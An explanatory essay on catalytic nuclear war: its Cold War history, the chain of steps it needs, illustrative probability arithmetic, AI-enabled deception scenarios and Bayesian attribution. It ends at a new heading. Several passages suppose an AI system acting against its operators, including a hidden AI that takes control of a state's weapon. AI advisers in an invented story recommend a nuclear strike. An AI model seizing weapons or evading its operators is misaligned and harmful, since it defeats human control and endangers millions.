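# Catalytic nuclear war and the misattribution of a limited strike

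## What a catalytic war is and the steps it requires

A catalytic nuclear war is a war between two nuclear powers that a third party sets off, usually by a strike that one of the two blames on the other. In the standard case, two nuclear-armed rivals are some weeks into a crisis, with forces on alert and each government expecting the worst of the other. A single nuclear weapon explodes at one side's military base, and nobody claims responsibility. The rival is the obvious suspect. It denies the attack, but a guilty state would do the same. If the victim fires at its rival and the rival answers in kind, the two are at war over an attack that neither of them ordered.

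No such war has happened. The third party, or catalyst, could be a state that expects to gain from the ruin of the other two, an armed group, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. It might want the war, or the two governments might misread something it did for another reason.

The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. James Johnson, a scholar of military technology, revived the idea in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson 2021). In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he explains the comparison by saying that the third party is unscathed by the process it began. A catalyst also cannot force a reaction that the ingredients have no tendency to undergo, and a catalytic war likewise requires an existing quarrel. An unexplained explosion in a country without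 a nuclear-armed enemy would probably lead only to an investigation. The word "unscathed" fits badly, however, because a state that provoked a large nuclear war would suffer from the fallout and the wrecked world economy along with everyone else, and it would escape punishment only for as long as nobody found it out.

*Joint Pub 1-02* (1998), the Defense Department's dictionary of military terms, defines a "catalytic attack" as one meant to bring about war between major powers "through the disguised machinations of a third power". It lists "catalytic war" as a term not to be used, but strategists still use it, and in a wider sense. The dictionary's definition covers only a deliberate plot by a "power". It leaves out cases involving an armed group, a machine, or an act that was never meant to start a war, even though the two governments would face the same decisions.

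### Three Cold War meanings

By 1962 the idea was the subject of a journal article, Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war*, and appeared in the best-known American writing on nuclear strategy. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, Herman Kahn (1962), who founded the Hudson Institute, a policy research centre, imagined a nation that loses two cities to missiles fired from submarines when several countries own submarines of that type. He presumed that nobody could tell which country was responsible. This is the disguised strike, in which the catalyst hides its identity and the wrong state may be blamed.

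"Catalytic war" and related terms were also used for a war that an ally might start openly, with everybody knowing who had fired first. Britain and France built small nuclear forces of their own in the 1950s and 1960s, and some American officials and strategists worried that one of them could trigger a general war. London or Paris would fire a few weapons at the Soviet Union, Moscow would hit back at the whole alliance, and Washington would be in a war it had not chosen. *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking* (Hoell, 2026) traces the American case against these forces. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's objections, which he gave to NATO ministers in Athens in May 1962, were close to the worry about a trigger but not quite the same. He wanted a single, centrally controlled campaign if nuclear war came. He thought weak independent forces made poor deterrents, and he warned that if Moscow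 expected one of them to act alone, it would have a reason to destroy that force first. By 2016 the official view had reversed, and NATO's Warsaw communiqué praised the separate British and French centres of decision because they complicate an adversary's calculations. Hoell's arguments against new nuclear-armed allies in Asia still include the risk that such an ally could escalate a crisis against American wishes.

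The political scientist Vipin Narang gave "catalytic" its third meaning. In a catalytic posture, a state holds a few nuclear weapons mainly to alarm a powerful patron, usually the United States, into intervening on its behalf. The state hopes for American diplomacy or protection, and nobody involved wants a nuclear war. A 2015 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk lists this posture with the two others in Narang's book on regional nuclear powers, assured retaliation (a promise to hit back after an attack) and asymmetric escalation (a threat to use nuclear weapons early against a conventional invasion), and names the three states that began with the catalytic posture.

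South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs. If the fighting in southern Africa turned badly against it, the government planned to tell Washington or another major power about them in confidence, hoping the news would bring help. It never had to carry out the plan, and it dismantled the weapons around 1990.

Israel relied on the posture in the 1970s, when fear of an Israeli nuclear detonation gave the American government good reason to keep supplying Israel with conventional arms. Accounts differ on whether Israel deliberately let Washington see nuclear preparations during the October 1973 war.

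Pakistan followed in the late 1980s, with a small, untested arsenal and a dispute with India over Kashmir that was likely to bring in American mediators. It later moved to asymmetric escalation.

From here on, "catalytic war" means the kind of war in Kahn's example, in which a third party acts in secret and two other powers fight.

### The five steps

For a disguised strike to end in war, five things have to happen in order.

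1. The strike itself. Somebody sets off a nuclear weapon against the victim's territory or forces, so the catalyst needs a weapon of its own or control of somebody else's. Many analysts have thought the whole idea far-fetched on this ground alone, since a terrorist group is unlikely to get one.

2. Concealment. The catalyst's part stays hidden for as long as the victim is making up its mind. That may be hours or weeks, and discovery a year later would come too late to help.

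3. Blame on a rival. Concealment does not supply this step. A government that does not know who attacked it may simply say so, and then it has nobody to shoot at.

4. Retaliation before correction. The victim strikes the rival before new evidence, or a denial that it believes, changes its mind.

5. The counter-strike. The rival knows that it did not start this, so the victim's retaliation looks to it like unprovoked aggression, and it fires back. It could also absorb the blow and open talks, in which case the world has seen two nuclear attacks and a catastrophe, though not yet a nuclear war between the two.

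The chain breaks if any one of these steps fails. Blame, retaliation and counter-strike are also government decisions, and people involved in making them can object. Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of nuclear strategy, argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that wars result from decisions rather than accidents. He concluded that preventing war requires constraining those decisions as well as preventing accidents. Similarly, in a passage from *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) reproduced in Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), Kahn separated making a war-causing event less likely from making it less likely that such an event, once it has happened, leads to war.

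In a 2016 episode, the later steps began and then failed. A website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister believed the report and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the report was fiction, and the matter ended there. Johnson's essay uses this as a warning, which is fair, since a minister of a nuclear state did believe a fake report. But Pakistan had responded only with a tweet when the correction came. The hoax also involved no explosion or deaths, so it is weak evidence about how long a government would wait before retaliating for the loss of a base.

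Johnson argues that the catalyst may not need a nuclear weapon. In one of his scenarios, a hidden party runs a deception in cyberspace against two nuclear rivals at once, each concludes that the other is attacking it, and one launches what it takes to be a pre-emptive strike. He calls this general pattern a double-sided catalytic attack. The deception replaces the opening explosion, but the other steps stay much the same. The deceiver still has to stay hidden, and somebody still has to fire before the truth comes out. Johnson states that the scenarios are invented, and for another of them he suggests ways to defuse the crisis, including a quiet back-channel message from the accused state.

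### How the steps multiply

To find the chance of the whole chain, multiply the chance of each step, taking each one on the assumption that the steps before it have already happened:

P(war) = P(strike) × P(concealment) × P(blame) × P(retaliation) × P(counter-strike)

If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. Once the bomb has gone off, four steps remain, and the chance of war rises to about 6%. The result depends heavily on the chance assigned to each step. At 20% a step, the full chain succeeds about once in 3,000 tries, at 80% about one time in three, and at 90% more than half the time. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has the data to estimate the real chances.

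Treating the steps in this calculation as independent is an error, because a crisis makes several of them more likely at once. It supplies a suspect, puts both sides' forces on alert, and leaves less time to correct a mistake. Johnson adds that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about the other side and are less likely to do the careful work needed for a confident finding.

A second set of made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the two rivals are in crisis half the time, and each of the five steps has an 80% chance during a crisis and a 20% chance in calm. Each step still has a 50% chance on average, so multiplying the averages would again give 3%. But the chance of all five steps happening is 33% in a crisis and 0.03% in calm, which averages to about 16%, about five times as high. Nearly all the danger is in the crisis half, and a catalyst that wanted a war would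 know that. If it waited for a crisis and then struck, the four remaining steps would all happen about 41% of the time on these numbers.

A crisis may also make some steps less likely. The victim's intelligence services are already watching the rival's forces closely and may be able to tell that no weapon left them. The two governments may also be in hourly contact, with a reason to believe each other that they would lack outside a crisis. Overall, though, a crisis should raise the odds of a catalytic war.

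### What the victim can afford to wait for

Whether the victim retaliates at once depends heavily on whether it takes the explosion for a limited strike or the start of a disarming attack. A limited strike uses one or a few weapons. *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions*, a University of Illinois teaching glossary, describes limited war as the deliberate use of a fraction of the available warheads and notes the nickname "sending signals with pain". A disarming attack aims to destroy enough of the other side's nuclear forces and command posts to prevent a serious reply, which against a large arsenal would take hundreds of warheads. One bomb at one base cannot disarm a major nuclear power, but the victim may still fear that more are coming.

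That fear weighs most on a state with vulnerable weapons. If an enemy could destroy its missiles and bombers in half an hour, the state has to use them or risk losing them. Forces that would survive a first attack remove this pressure because their owner can retaliate later, in what the Illinois glossary calls a second strike. Schelling's examples from 1960 were hardened underground missile sites, mobile missiles, missiles on submarines and bombers kept in the air. The glossary calls a situation crisis-stable when neither side has much reason to strike first in a crisis. Kahn noted that a government confident its forces will survive can hold back, and that its enemy, knowing this, need not be quick to strike either. When both sides are vulnerable, he thought, even a minor crisis or an accident could start a war.

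Early warning is the other way to protect a force, because it allows a country to launch before the enemy's weapons land. Radars and satellites with infrared sensors detect missiles in flight or at launch, and in 1960 the United States was also preparing a "bomb-alarm" system to report nuclear explosions on its own soil the instant they occurred. Schelling disliked depending on early warning. With a system that can react within fifteen minutes, leaders must choose, whenever the alarm sounds, between perhaps starting a war over a false signal and perhaps losing the means to reply to a real one. He wanted the money spent on forces that could survive an attack, partly so that Americans could take time to check the origin of "accidents or mischief" and the Russians, knowing this, could do the same. The victim in the opening case would have minutes to respond if it relied on warning, and weeks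 if its forces could survive an attack. A warning network can show that a missile was launched and roughly from where, but not who gave the order.

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack and on whose orders. It is usually a matter of degree. Advisers tell a government that they have low, moderate or high confidence that a certain state was responsible, and the government must decide whether that is enough to justify killing people. Misattribution means blaming a party that did not order the attack. The culprit may deliberately cause it by making the attack look like someone else's work, which is called a false flag, but the culprit's silence and a plausible suspect can also be enough. Kahn noted that an obvious suspect would make the attack safer for the real attacker.

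A government can also know where a weapon came from without knowing who ordered its use. Scientists may be able to learn from the debris what kind of weapon exploded and where its material was made. But even if they traced it with high confidence to the rival's arsenal, the victim would still not know whether the rival's leaders had ordered the strike, since a stolen warhead or one fired by a mutinous crew would leave the same debris.

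## How a third party could start a nuclear war, in theory

In an essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, Kahn listed five ways a nuclear war could begin, in what he took to be roughly their order of likelihood. Catalytic war, started by a third nation, came last, after accident, a contest of threats in which neither side gives way, deliberate calculation, and the growth of a smaller conflict. He gave no figure for catalytic war. For accidental war, he said it would be hard to convince him that the chance was above one in ten a year, and that even one in a hundred would be too high to live with for long. At one in a hundred a year, the chance of at least one accidental war in thirty years is about 26%.

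Anyone who takes catalytic war more seriously than Kahn did has to explain why a third party would want it and, with more difficulty, why one explosion would be enough to cause it.

### Who would want such a war

Kahn listed two kinds of catalyst, an ambitious third nation and a desperate one. An ambitious state would expect to come out ahead if two stronger powers ruined each other. Kahn described this type elsewhere in the essay, while discussing who might build weapons that no cautious government would want. It would be rich and skilled enough to have advanced arms, yet willing to gamble everything, like Germany in 1933. He thought China was the leading candidate over the following decade or two. A desperate state is already losing something it cannot bear to lose, such as a war with a neighbour, and hopes a larger war will rescue it.

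Neither motive is easy to act on. The ambitious state has a future to protect, so it must stay hidden for good and believe that it can prosper in whatever world is left. The desperate state needs only a few days of concealment, because it has little to lose from discovery afterwards. But everyone can see that it is losing a war, so if a nuclear weapon goes off in a place that might bring a great power in on its side, that power's intelligence service will suspect it early.

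In 1962 Kahn addressed the problem of motive by assuming that nuclear weapons would spread widely, perhaps even to private organisations. With that many owners, somebody would have a reason to start a catalytic war. If the price of a bomb fell to $100,000 or so, he wrote, almost any fanatic in the middle class of a rich country could save up for one, and a private group could use suitcase bombs to provoke a war between two nations. He thought the world might have thirty or forty years before its system of security reached breaking point.

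Kahn's 1962 argument depended on many owners having nuclear weapons that nobody could tell apart. More than sixty years later, only nine states own them, and there is no open market in bombs. A review of Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb*, in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), makes the related point that proliferation has stayed limited enough for nuclear rivalries to form pairs, however awkwardly.

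Kahn also described a version with no third party, which he called an "arranged accident". Large states dislike looking like aggressors, so one that wanted to disarm a small nuclear state might stage or counterfeit a missile launch by that state and use the incident as its excuse. An accused government that knows it fired nothing therefore has at least two explanations for the explosion: a hidden outsider did it, or the supposed victim did it to itself. If it settles on the second explanation, it will see the accusation as the start of an attack and is unlikely to help with the investigation.

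### An explosion needs a decision

Schelling looked for explanations of how an incident could lead to a war and found that novelists had worked harder on the question than analysts had. The closest example of a catalytic war in his survey is Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*. In Schelling's retelling, Albania bombs Naples, and then an unidentified attacker bombs Tel Aviv. The Americans and British make threatening gestures at Cairo, Cairo bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia after somebody has had to decide within minutes. Schelling thought this plot made war too easy to start. Shute had included false alarms, misunderstandings and several small nuclear powers, but he had also made Russia and China eager for war before the first bomb fell, so almost any event would have started one.

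In ordinary times, a government deciding whether to launch compares starting a war with having no war, and starting one looks terrible. After an unexplained explosion, it may instead be comparing a war that it starts with a war that the enemy starts an hour later. Schelling argued that a threat that works well in the first situation can fail in the second. Promising to devastate anyone who attacks does little to calm a government that expects devastation whether it attacks or not.

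Suppose, for illustration, that a government expects to lose 30 million people in a war that it starts, because its first strike would destroy many of the enemy's weapons, and 100 million in a war that the enemy starts. If it counts only expected deaths, striking first looks better once it thinks an attack is more than 30% likely. Now suppose that most of the enemy's weapons are on submarines at sea. A first strike would destroy few of them, so the government would expect to lose 95 million people even if it struck first. It would then have to be more than 95% sure that an attack was coming before striking first looked better, and a single bomb of unknown origin would not make it that sure.

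A country gains nothing by striking first if the enemy's nuclear forces would survive the attack. It also has time to investigate a strike on itself if its own forces are survivable, because waiting would not leave it unable to retaliate.

The other side knows this, so it has less reason to expect a panicked launch and try to prevent it. In the example, survivable forces raise the certainty a government needs before it strikes and lower its estimate of the danger.

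Schelling argued that a force can be prone to accidents without being prone to accidental war. His example was the proposal to keep some American bombers in the air at all times. Critics said this would cause more accidents, and he was willing to suppose they were right. But with part of the force safely airborne, an ambiguous event on the ground would put less pressure on the president to act. By the same reasoning, a third party trying to start a war is more likely to succeed with a country that has few accidents but whose missiles could all be destroyed in half an hour than with one that has frequent accidents and a secure force.

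Kahn's essay imagines an extreme case in which there is no decision left to make. A "Doomsday Machine", buried and connected to sensors across the United States, would destroy the earth if its computer detected perhaps five nuclear bombs exploding on American soil. Kahn objected that the machine left no room for human judgement if something went wrong. It would also have been ideal for a catalyst, since anyone with five bombs could have set it off. He reported that in two years of briefings nearly everyone rejected the idea, except some intellectuals, especially certain scientists and engineers.

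Two governments do not have to establish who was responsible for an incident to avoid war over it. Schelling suggested that after an accident, or possible mischief by a third party, Washington and Moscow might be unable to establish what had happened but could still show each other that neither was reacting as if an attack had begun. Inspectors invited to an air base could report that the bombers were on the ground. This requires much less proof than attribution, and two frightened governments could probably provide it sooner.

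### Why a rival bent on war would not send one bomb

The explosion itself also gives the victim of a single explosion evidence. Soviet officials often raised the worry that a deranged American pilot might attack Russia alone. Kahn thought an attack by one plane was most unlikely to start a war. He gave no detailed reason, but his arithmetic on a surprise missile attack suggests one.

Kahn took the American bomber force as it then stood, at about fifty home bases, and supposed that the Soviet Union had 300 missiles the Americans did not know about, or six for each base. If each missile has a one in two chance of working, a base survives only when all six fail, which happens one time in 64. The chance that all fifty bases are destroyed is then about 45%, slightly lower than Kahn's estimate of better than even. There is about a 36% chance that exactly one base survives and an 18% chance that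 two or more do. So even with 300 missiles and complete surprise, the attacker would more likely than not face some retaliation. Kahn added that real attacks can go wrong in many ways that these calculations leave out.

By the same calculation, one missile has an even chance of destroying one base out of fifty, and launching it would give up the surprise that the whole plan depended on. Kahn noted that if the Soviets gained a secret lead in missiles, they might feel unable to reveal it, because the Americans could respond by keeping bombers in the air. A nuclear explosion would be a much stronger warning than an announcement of such a lead. A government that meant to disarm its rival would launch everything at once, so a single explosion followed by an hour without another is fairly good evidence that no such attack is under way.

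The single-weapon argument has two limits. First, it assumes that the weapon hit something replaceable. One bomb on a capital city might kill the people entitled to order a reply, and officers who feared that the leadership was gone could not be as reassured by the silence that followed. Second, it applies only to a rival that wants to win a nuclear war. Kahn himself imagined governments using a weapon or two as a demonstration, even in a quarrel over fishing rights, and a rival with that aim might well send one bomb. The victim could then reasonably go on suspecting its rival, while having good reason to think that the rival was not about to fire hundreds more. The argument therefore weakens the case for striking back within minutes, but does much less to show that the rival is innocent.

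### When the hurry comes back

This reasoning is strongest in peacetime, between two countries with large and well-hidden arsenals. Kahn wrote in 1960 that almost all authorities agreed that striking first still brought great advantages, enough to make a pre-emptive strike look reasonable to a government that thought an attack was probably coming. His essay describes how two governments could come to believe this about each other without a third party's involvement.

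A government receives an ambiguous warning and wisely does not fire, but as a precaution it sends its bombers up and its crews to their posts. These measures remove some of the normal physical and legal safeguards. The other side mistakes them for preparations to attack and takes precautions of its own, which seem to confirm the original warning. Kahn quoted a Soviet delegate, Arkady Sobolev, who described a version of this to the UN Security Council in April 1958. Sobolev asked what would happen if Soviet bombers also took off towards American territory whenever a meteor appeared on a radar screen, and the two fleets met over the Arctic. Each side would conclude that the other was attacking.

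This mechanism would serve a catalyst better than a direct accusation. The catalyst's bomb would only have to cause the first alarm, and after that each side would be reacting to what the other was actually doing. Evidence that cleared the rival of the explosion would not explain why its submarines had put to sea.

Alerts are also difficult to end. Schelling pointed out that two countries on extraordinary alert may deter each other quite well, but whichever relaxes first exposes itself to the other. While both wait, accidents and false alarms are more frequent and more alarming. He wanted governments to work out in advance how they would stand down together, perhaps with temporary inspections that neither would accept in normal times. Without such a plan, the danger from a single explosion could last well after investigators had identified its cause.

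In the hardest case in Kahn's essay, an American submarine accidentally fires some of its missiles at the United States, and its captain manages to tell Washington before they land. The American government therefore knows that the Soviet Union is innocent. But the Soviets may see nuclear explosions in America without knowing whose missiles caused them, and they may decide that it is too dangerous to wait for the American reaction. Even if they do know, they may doubt that the Americans will wait. Washington can follow this reasoning, so it may also feel pressure to strike first, even though it knows the Soviets did nothing. Good attribution would not be enough to prevent this war. Each government would also need to know what the other knew and have some grounds for believing that the other would act on it.

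Kahn still ranked this possibility low because he believed that leaders who are consciously in control of events are much more likely to draw back and accept the risk than to make war certain, especially at a moment they did not choose. Much of the disagreement over catalytic war is about how far to trust that judgement when leaders have ten minutes to decide.

A policy of launching on warning leaves leaders the least time to decide, but it would do little to directly help a third party with one bomb. The policy applies to reports of many missiles in flight, and a bomb hidden in a truck produces no such report. The bomb might make leaders more likely to believe the next false alarm, but the third party would then need a false alarm as well.

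By the 1980s some American scholars had stopped trying to rank the routes to war. *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), which came out of a Harvard project on avoiding nuclear war, argued that nobody could know how such a war might begin or whether anyone could control it. According to The New York Review of Books, it concluded that the West therefore had to avoid any war, of any size, that might draw in both the Western and Soviet alliances. This is a sensible response to the risk of catalytic war, because if a third party can do much harm only when two nuclear powers are already close to fighting, keeping them from reaching that point protects against plots that nobody has thought of.

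### Forgery in place of a bomb

A bomb is hard to get, and a single explosion does not look like the start of a disarming attack. Johnson's revival of the idea avoids both problems by replacing the bomb with digital deception. His 2021 article argued that such deception was becoming a more accessible and plausible alternative to acquiring a nuclear weapon or building a crude one. A third party could use forged images, false reports or intrusions into computer networks to persuade a nuclear state that its rival was about to attack. His 2023 book extends the argument to states without nuclear weapons and to armed groups. According to Arms Control Today, these outsiders would be exploiting the arsenals of the nuclear powers, so all the weapons used would belong to the states drawn into the war.

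His Modern War Institute essay sketches three scenarios. In the first, a group floods the internet with fake satellite images and other data that seem to show a country moving its mobile missile launchers, and that country's rival attacks first. In the second, a state hires hackers to plant a forged video of one country's generals planning a surprise attack on another, so that the second country's intelligence systems will pick it up. The third and most interesting is the double-sided attack.

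He calls the deceiver A and the rivals B and C. A, which is not a state, uses false data and social media activity to make each rival blame the other. Because they are in the middle of a crisis, neither checks carefully. B strikes first and C strikes back, starting the war that A wanted.

Deceiving both countries has an advantage over deceiving one. If A deceived only B, B would be alarmed but C would be calm and puzzled. If A deceives both, each is already suspicious when it notices the other's forces moving, and those movements are real. This is Kahn's chain of precautions, started by a deception. The deception has to last only until each side has real evidence of the other's hostile preparations.

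The same feature is also a weakness. If the governments of B and C speak even briefly, each will hear the other complain of an attack that it knows it did not carry out. Either might think that the other was lying, but two matching complaints should make a competent official think of a third party sooner than a single explosion would. The back-channel message that Johnson suggests for the launcher scenario could start that conversation.

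The scenario also passes quickly over B's decision to attack. Johnson's catalyst creates the impression of an imminent attack in a situation where pre-emption is "considered the most profitable strategy". This relies on the premise Schelling identified in 1960, that a country gains greatly by striking first, and forged evidence of an attack does not make that premise true. If B attacked a country with missile submarines at sea, it would invite its own destruction because of some computer data. Johnson seems aware of this, since he expects the pressure to be greatest on states that have weaker command systems or feel their survival is in question, and he names North Korea, Pakistan and India. His thesis is much more convincing for rivalries like theirs than for the United States and Russia.

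He does explain why leaders might get the calculation wrong. In a 2023 article for War on the Rocks, he applied Schelling's work on crises to AI and listed catalytic escalation alongside the accidental and inadvertent kinds. He argued that speed, false information and reduced human involvement leave more to chance in a crisis. In other work, he adds that officials may trust a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, and that large amounts of data make any one item harder to check.

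*AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2022) uses a short story about a clash near Taiwan in 2025 to show how this might happen. At 06:30 a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. Within twenty minutes, bots, forged videos and false-flag operations inflame the dispute. An American AI system that advises on strategy recommends a show of force, and the White House sends a bomber over the strait. A Chinese system then advises a limited conventional strike on American bases, and at 07:55 the American system recommends an immediate limited nuclear strike. Millions die, and afterwards neither side can work out why its system gave the advice it did.

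Nobody in the story set out to cause a war between the two countries, and the collision was an accident. The false-flag operations speed up the escalation, but it matters more that two governments accept a machine's advice to attack a nuclear power within minutes of receiving it. A reader who finds that believable will worry about governments' own software at least as much as about a hidden plotter. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* comes close to this position. It holds that governments are unlikely to hand the launch decision to machines, but that AI raises the risk through arms racing, miscalculation and the pace of events, none of which requires a catalyst.

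But Johnson also wrote in the 2022 article that AI could reduce fears of a disarming attack by protecting missile submarines and other launch platforms from an enemy's countermeasures. It could also give commanders a better picture of events and more time to decide. If AI does strengthen survivable forces, it would remove the main condition his scenarios depend on.

### What cheap forgery changes

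Of the five steps, the strike itself becomes far easier with forgery because nobody has to build or steal a bomb. This is the largest gain in Johnson's argument, but it shrinks as the deception gets more ambitious. False posts on social media are easy to produce, but interfering with the satellites and radars that a government relies on for early warning is much harder. Johnson concedes that such interference would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to lower the barrier.

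A forged recording of a rival's generals also helps a third party direct blame, because it implicates the rival. A bomb doesn't identify its sender, so the victim has to infer the culprit from what else is happening in the world.

Faking an event is in one respect harder to conceal than setting off a real bomb, because the forger has to hide that the event never happened as well as who was responsible. If analysts expose the fake, the case for war collapses even if they never learn who made it. Israel's denial was enough to end the 2016 hoax, but a denial would not work after a real explosion, which leaves physical evidence.

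Getting a government to retaliate before it discovers the mistake looks at least as hard with a forgery as with a bomb, and usually harder. A real explosion kills people, the public wants a response, and the government has grounds for thinking that somebody has already crossed the nuclear threshold. With a forgery, nobody has died, and the government would have to start a nuclear war itself, based on intelligence about what its enemy was going to do, while its own radars and satellites showed no missiles in the air. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack, an episode that Johnson blames on weak institutional checks, but it did not fire.

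Once one country has actually used nuclear weapons on another, the country under attack is about as likely to strike back whether a bomb or a video started the crisis.

Because forgery takes few resources, a forger can try repeatedly. If each attempt had one chance in a thousand of starting a war, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts would succeed is almost 10%. Real attempts would not be independent, since governments that have been fooled, or have watched others being fooled, tend to check more carefully. But a hundred exposed hoaxes might also lead officials to ignore a true warning, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

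Most of Johnson's real examples show people making fakes, and few show governments acting on them. In 2014, residents of St. Mary Parish in Louisiana received a text message about toxic fumes from a chemical plant explosion that never happened, and fake news pages and a video backed it up. In 2017, a forged video on Russian social media claimed that an American B-52 had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. These cases confirm that an outsider can produce a convincing lie on a military subject and spread it widely, but they are weak evidence of how a president would respond to one.

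South Asia is a more relevant setting. Johnson found it easy to imagine a motivated outsider starting a nuclear crisis in the India-Pakistan confrontation of 2019, which involved cross-border terrorism, disputed territory and nuclear threats on social media. The two countries fought again in May 2025. In *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, Park (2026) treats those clashes, along with the wars between Israel and Iran and between Russia and Ukraine, as signs that states with nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed backers have become readier to fight conventional wars. If Park is right, a catalyst will have more crises to exploit. But the 2025 clashes ended without either side using a nuclear weapon, even though the fighting was real and each government could blame the other without forged evidence.

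## When to retaliate if the attacker is uncertain

A government that cannot be certain who bombed it has to decide how much confidence is enough. Suppose that punishing the guilty party is worth B to the victim, and that striking an innocent one costs it C, with doing nothing counted as zero. If the victim's confidence in its suspect's guilt is p, retaliation brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)C. The gain is larger only when

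p > C / (B + C)

If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50%. If striking an innocent country is nine times as bad as striking a guilty one is good, the threshold is 90%.

John Kaplan, a law professor, applied this reasoning to juries in 1968. As Koppl (2018) restates it, a court should convict only if the expected cost of acquittal exceeds the expected benefit. Old maxims about justice also imply thresholds if read as ratios of costs. Voltaire thought it better to acquit two guilty people than to condemn one innocent person, which implies a threshold of 67%. Benjamin Franklin's version had a hundred guilty people, which implies 99%. Such maxims help to justify a criminal standard between 90% and 99%, according to *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026).

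Unlike a convict, a guilty nuclear state can strike back, so B has to be the value of punishment minus the expected harm from that state's reply. If punishment is worth 10 and there is an even chance of a reply that does harm worth 30, B is 10 − 15, or −5, and the victim should not retaliate even when it is certain who attacked. The threshold matters only if the victim would retaliate against a proven culprit, so the rest of this section assumes that it would.

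### An invented investigation

In an example with made-up numbers, a victim has four suspects and a 90% threshold for retaliating. Before seeing any evidence, the victim thinks there is a 60% chance that state A, its main rival, ordered the strike. It gives 25% to a second nuclear state, 10% to a terrorist group, and 5% to a hidden AI that got control of one of A's weapons.

Scientists then report that the debris matches A's weapons. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities by multiplying each suspect's starting probability by the chance of finding such debris if that suspect were responsible, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The debris would very probably match if either State A or the AI had used one of A's weapons. It probably would not match if the second state were responsible, but it might if the terrorists were, because they could have stolen their weapon from A.

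| Suspect | Before | Chance of this debris | Product | After | After, with the AI left off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A, on its leaders' orders | 60% | 0.95 | 0.5700 | 86.4% | 93.1% |
| Second nuclear state | 25% | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Terrorist group | 10% | 0.30 | 0.0300 | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| Hidden AI using A's weapon | 5% | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 7.2% | not considered |

If analysts consider all four suspects, they calculate a probability of about 86% that state A was the attacker, and the victim does not retaliate. If they don't think of the AI, the same debris and equally correct arithmetic give about 93%, and the victim retaliates.

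Leaving a possible cause off the list gives it a starting probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Its share of the probability goes to the listed suspects, mostly to the one that best fits the evidence. In this example, any starting probability above about 2.3% for the AI, with the other three suspects keeping their proportions, is enough to keep state A's probability below 90%.

Analysts could assign a 5% probability to causes they have not thought of, but they would then have to estimate how likely the debris would be under a cause they cannot describe. If they guessed 0.95, they would get the 86% result. If they guessed 0.30, the probability that state A was responsible would be 91%, and the victim would retaliate.

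More debris would not help the analysts choose between state A and the AI, because both explanations predict the same debris. The odds between the two were 12 to 1 before the report (60 to 5) and are still 12 to 1 after it (0.5700 to 0.0475). Even if better samples ruled out the second state and the terrorists, the probability that A was responsible could not rise above 12 in 13, or 92.3%. A victim that put C at nineteen times B would need 95%, so no amount of debris evidence would bring it to its threshold.

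Evidence about orders could help show whether State A's leaders or the AI launched the strike. Suppose the victim's intelligence service searches the data it has collected from A's command network and finds no sign of a launch order. Suppose also it would find nothing 30% of the time if A's leaders had given the order, since they would have tried to hide it, and 90% of the time if they had not. The probability that State A was responsible then falls from 86% to 68%, and the odds that it was State A rather than the AI fall from 12:1 to 4:1.

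Much depends on the starting probabilities, which investigators cannot get from the debris. If a hidden AI is thought a thousand times less likely than a hostile rival to be the attacker, adding it to the list of suspects changes almost nothing. But the 60% assigned to state A is also a judgement, and a crisis raises it before there is any physical evidence.

### Hiding behind a likelier suspect

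The example treats the starting probabilities as fixed, but in practice they depend on how each suspect behaves, and the suspects know it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies this using a game-theoretic model motivated mainly by cyberattacks.

The game has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets a chance to strike, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, meaning everything it can learn about the event. Because of errors in the signal, the defender may miss an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. It chooses whom to retaliate against, if anyone. An attacker gains by attacking and loses if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains by retaliating against the guilty and loses by retaliating against the innocent.

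The defender's best policy is again to retaliate when its confidence in the attribution exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the difference in value between a correct and a mistaken retaliation at 1 and write y for the value of a correct one. The benefit B of a correct retaliation is then y, the loss C from a mistaken one is 1 − y, and the threshold is also 1 − y.

Each kind of error has happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian intrusion that turned out to be a test by hackers the party's Michigan branch had hired. Iran for a time blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage for the damage that the Stuxnet worm did to its centrifuges. In 1998 the Pentagon at first blamed Iraq for break-ins to its networks that three teenagers had carried out.

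The attackers in the model affect one another even though none cares what happens to the others. Suppose that two states are equally likely to attack and that the defender's signal does not distinguish them. After an attack, the defender assigns each a 50% probability of being responsible. If the first state becomes three times as aggressive, the probabilities shift to 75% for the first and 25% for the second. The second state can now attack at less risk, so it attacks more often. Others can "hide behind" an aggressive state, as the researchers put it. American officials say that Russian military intelligence did something similar in 2018, when it routed a cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

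The model also lets one attacker imitate others. Other things being equal, it imitates the most aggressive ones, because the defender most readily believes a signal that points to them. A nuclear state that makes frequent threats may frighten its enemy, but it also becomes easier for another attacker to frame.

### When better detection makes things worse

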